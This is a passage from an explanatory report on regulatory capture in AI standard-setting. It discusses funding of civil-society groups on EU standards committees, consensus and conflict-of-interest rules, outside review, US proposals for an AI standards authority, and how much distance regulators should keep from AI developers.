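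The EU helps to pay for the work of the four organisations that it accredits to represent neglected interests on standards committees. The European Commission gives these yearly averages, which cover standards of every kind, not just those for AI:

| Organisation | Represents | Average yearly grant |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
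| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation | Workers | €366,000 |

The total is about €4.2 million, of which Small Business Standards gets 39 per cent and the unions 9 per cent.

In a 2025 evaluation, the Commission found that EU money covered most of these organisations' costs and that they were participating more in technical committees. But a larger grant doesn't always mean more work on AI. ECOS gets more than twice as much as the unions, yet it seems only to monitor JTC 21, while the unions lead a task group and join technical discussions.

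The four organisations still report obstacles. Standards take years to write, which is expensive, and the organisations lack people with the right skills. They find it hard to contribute to international standards, and they think patchy participation in national committees weakens them at the European level.

For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts from standards bodies, rival organisations, governments and companies, and heard similar complaints. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another thought a newcomer needed more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months, so someone who joined at the start of a short project might be ready only as it ended. Roberts and Ziosi therefore recommend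 small, ongoing grants, particularly for academics and people from poorer countries.

Wider participation also slowed the work. Some interviewees said that many participants could not attend consistently, so new members kept joining and reopened questions the committee had nearly settled. Steadier funding might reduce this problem by allowing the same delegates to keep attending.

Groups can also be heard without having power over the decision. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of America's national banks, proposed to exempt them from more state laws. It received over 2,700 comments, and the vast majority of those that were not form letters opposed the plan. Kwak reports that the agency made some changes but kept the central part. It may have had good legal reasons, but the number of critics clearly did not decide the outcome. The four accredited organisations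 are in a similar position on JTC 21, where they can argue but not vote.

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, suggest a stronger rule, which would require consensus on a standard within each stakeholder group. Suppose a committee has 100 members, 15 of them from civil society, and 12 of those 15 object to a pass mark that everyone else accepts. Overall support is 88 per cent, so the chair could declare a consensus after a genuine effort to resolve the objections. Under their rule, the committee could not adopt the pass mark, because only 3 of the 15 civil society members support it.

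However, the rule would give industry the same veto. On a committee where developers are a minority, they could block a strict test they would otherwise have to accept. Deciding who belongs to which group would probably also be difficult, given the dispute over how to classify JTC 21's consultants.

### Changing what people stand to gain

Kwak proposes a longer ban on former regulators lobbying their old agency. The revolving door creates friendships between regulators and people in industry, and he points out that these can influence even officials who would never take an industry job. A longer ban might weaken such ties, but he cites no agency where it has done so.

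The career studies described earlier give only limited support. The broadcasting commissioners' votes suggest that future jobs can influence decisions, but the bank regulators' CVs do not suggest that regulators were trading leniency for jobs.

A lobbying ban would also miss many of the job changes that matter in AI. It would not cover an evaluator who leaves a government institute to design tests for a developer, because she is not lobbying anyone. A ban on taking the job would stop her, but it would also make it harder for the institute to recruit, because developers are the main employers of people with her skills.

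A cheaper safeguard is to disclose affiliations. If JTC 21 published its members' employers and its consultants' clients, delegates could tell when several people were speaking for one company. Mueller and Yoo also want rules on conflicts of interest, such as a duty to disclose patents in advance. Without that duty, a company could steer a committee towards a method it had patented and then charge everyone who used it.

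Disclosure alone probably won't change a committee's membership. The French, British and Dutch national committees publish their members, and industry has a majority on all three. Disclosure would be more useful to outsiders trying to find the cause of a decision. With a list of members' employers, researchers could check whether members without industry ties had proposed different tests. That comparison is the second of the four tests for a shared outlook.

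A regulator's income can also affect its decisions. Before the financial crisis, the Office of Thrift Supervision, an American banking agency, depended on fees from the institutions it supervised. Kwak writes that it seemed to attract these "customers" by promising lax regulation. It let one bank, IndyMac, backdate new capital so that the bank looked stronger than it was. An AI standards body that depends on developers' voluntary contributions would have a similar reason to please them. A compulsory levy would be safer, since a developer could not threaten to withdraw its money after failing a test.

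### Changing how regulators think

Kwak thinks that removing the human side of dealings between regulators and industry isn't feasible, and probably isn't even desirable. Most of his other proposals would expose regulators to people and arguments they would not otherwise encounter.

One safeguard is to recruit people from more varied backgrounds. He quotes an employee of the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, on its office in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Almost all the inspectors there had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and some had been friends with the companies' staff all their lives. Inspectors from elsewhere would have had fewer such ties, but they might have missed faults that a former platform worker would notice.

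For AI, varied recruitment would mean hiring computer scientists from outside the industry and people with different training, such as nurses or aviation safety engineers. Safety engineers are used to grading harms by severity, which most AI safety benchmarks don't do. The effect would also depend on who does the hiring. The trustees of the American accounting board kept appointing people who already agreed with its theory, and dissent about fair value almost disappeared.

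Kwak also suggests official devil's advocates to argue against an agency's prevailing view. He cites an experiment in which people played plaintiffs and defendants in a legal dispute. Each side tended to judge the case in its own favour, but this bias disappeared when the participants had to list the weaknesses of their own positions, and they reached settlements more easily. However, the participants knew which side they were on. A regulator who has absorbed an industry's outlook thinks she is neutral, so she may find it harder to see what she should argue against.

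Expert dissent can fail as a safeguard. In 2005, two years before the global financial crisis began, Raghuram Rajan, a leading finance scholar, argued at the US Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the global financial system less stable. Donald Kohn, the Fed's vice chair, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, criticised him strongly, and the Fed did not change its policy.

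An official devil's advocate would be unlikely to have more standing than Rajan, who had prestige, a prominent platform and much the same training as his audience. Requiring his critics to answer him would not have helped, because they did answer. They may have honestly disagreed with him, since his warning looks more convincing now than it could have in 2005. To achieve more than Rajan, a devil's advocate would probably need some formal power, such as the power to make a committee write down, before it adopts a safety test, which findings would make it abandon the test.

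Outside review gives people with other loyalties a chance to object. In the United States, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews many agencies' rules and has issued guidelines on data quality and peer review. Kwak expects its staff, who deal with every subject, to have different friends and loyalties from the specialists at any one agency. He also thinks academics could bring in neglected research, but notes that they can be captured too.

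The best example in AI is the European Commission's refusal to accept ISO/IEC 42001. In that case the reviewers could rely on the law's definition of risk, but they would have less to rely on when reviewing a pass mark.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more ambitious safeguard, tripartism. A public-interest group would have full access to the regulatory process and could itself take action against companies that broke the rules. Groups would compete for this role, which should make it harder for industry to capture whichever one held it. In AI, a patients' organisation might see a developer's unredacted test results and go to court if the regulator ignored a serious fault.

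Some American insurance regulators have tried a related approach, giving consumers' advocates a role in regulation. Kwak cites Daniel Schwarcz, who studied these programmes and found both strengths and weaknesses. Tripartism would work less well for AI if the group had to hire its experts from the same small community as the regulator. The group could then enforce the rules more strictly but might not question the choice of test.

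### Who should write AI standards?

Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, want the EU to use two procedures, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. Standards bodies would still write standards that mainly make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety. The European Commission would preside over a more open process for the rest, producing "common specifications". This second process would apply where a product affects many groups in different settings, particularly if their interests conflict with the provider's or the issue is politically contentious.

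The emergency-call software shows that choosing between the procedures could be hard. A limit on missed heart attacks sets a minimum level of safety, but deciding how many callers with strong accents may wait longer is a question of fairness. Yeung and Shaw call for further work on the criteria.

The AI Act already allows the Commission to issue common specifications. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plan to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Public drafting would make it easier to see who proposed what. But it might not change the content much, since the Code of Practice leaves thresholds to developers even though independent experts led the drafting.

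Roberts and Ziosi would also limit traditional standards bodies to well-established problems and leave the newest ones to faster organisations, such as industry consortia and government AI institutes. For instance, a standards body might require a company to evaluate its model for bias, and a consortium would supply the benchmark.

Their case study is fairness in language models. Experts have not reached the consensus on fairness that a standard requires, and national laws differ. Under a rule of thumb used in the United States, a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's. For example, if 50 per cent of male applicants get an interview, at least 40 per cent of female applicants should. One interviewee said that a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain.

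Leaving details to faster organisations would keep standards bodies from endorsing untested measures, but it would move the most important choices to organisations where developers may have more influence. Roberts and Ziosi report that the newer organisations work more closely with AI companies, and that OpenAI and some other developers have largely stayed out of traditional standards committees. A balanced committee has little control over what companies test for if it only requires them to use a benchmark and a consortium chooses which one.

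Mueller and Yoo defend private standards by arguing that they should be compared with real governments rather than ideal ones. Companies also lobby legislators and dominate consultations, and regulation adapts more slowly than private standards. Chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and companies that build applications on those models do not always want the same things, so they can restrain each other. This is a reasonable point about rules that favour one kind of company, but it is less reassuring about a weak safety test that would suit all of them.

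Mueller and Yoo's main example is ICANN, the private organisation that manages internet names and numbers. It has separate policy bodies for different stakeholders, a board drawn from several constituencies, and review procedures. Even so, they acknowledge frequent complaints that the companies that sell and manage domain names have too much influence. They consider ICANN's survival evidence that private governance can work despite conflicting interests. But a captured organisation can also survive, and industry support may even help it do so.

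### Proposals for the United States

The developers' plan for their own standards authority has prompted rival designs. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, two of the council's fellows and Elham Tabassi, of the Brookings Institution, propose separating three functions:

- writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", with no money from AI companies
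- building shared testing equipment and software, which the companies could fund
- evaluating the models

They compare industry-funded evaluation with credit ratings before the financial crisis, when the companies that issued investments paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives on its board. But the three note concerns about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest. Counting public and industry seats would not detect this.

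Keeping developers' money away from the specifications would remove one material incentive, but it would not bring in people with a different outlook. The proposal acknowledges that testing expertise has become concentrated in private companies. It also warns that the public would not trust a body that examined only what companies and security agencies feared and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Preventing that would require people from outside both groups to help choose what to test. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, also for Brookings, Wheeler likewise wants to ensure that developers' decisions serve the public interest.

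Another proposal would use stock exchange rules. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, has filed proposed AI safety standards with the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). The standards would require annual independent examinations of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, and public reporting on them. The exchange already has standards on executive pay, environmental impact and other matters, and its rules allow it to remove companies that do not meet them.

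Its reach is limited, however. It opened in 2020 and took almost a year to list its first two companies, the software firms Twilio and Asana, according to Fortune's *Silicon Valley's Long-Term Stock Exchange finally lists its first companies* (2021). Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq instead, on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). A developer that dislikes the new standards can list elsewhere, much as American investment banks could leave the voluntary supervision programme before the crisis. The standards might still be useful if investors came to expect such examinations from every developer. Even then, an examiner who only checked whether a company followed its own policy would let the company choose the threshold.

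### The cost of distance

Many of these safeguards would keep regulators further from developers, which could also leave regulators less informed. Kwak cites work by Nolan McCarty showing that an agency may learn more from a company's behaviour when the two have similar goals. A developer that expects an evaluator to treat every admitted weakness as a reason to block a release has a strong incentive not to admit any.

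Mueller and Yoo add that regulators don't see what happens in companies' laboratories or hear the conversations at industry conferences, so they learn of new developments late. They give the example of the first draft of the EU's AI Act, which assumed that each AI system would have a particular use. The success of ChatGPT then forced legislators to rewrite it. But OpenAI had already released several versions of its GPT model, so officials could have learned about general-purpose systems by paying more attention to public information, without closer ties to the industry.

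Suppose a model has ten serious faults. A team that works closely with the developer finds eight, but the developer talks it out of three, so it acts on five. A distant team finds four and acts on all of them. The close team serves the public slightly better, despite its bias. If the law let the distant team inspect the model and the developer's records, it might find six and do better than the close team.

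A legal right of access can therefore make it easier for evaluators to stay independent. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal notes that American evaluators now get access at a company's discretion, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. They have to stay on good terms with the developer to keep working. A legal right to see the model would remove that pressure, although evaluators may still need the developer's engineers to explain what they are looking at.

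Regulators could also have evaluators who know a developer well report what its model can do, and let a separate group with more varied training and no industry ties decide how much risk is acceptable. This group would still rely on the evaluators for facts, so it would need the power and budget to order tests for harms that the evaluators and the developer had left out.
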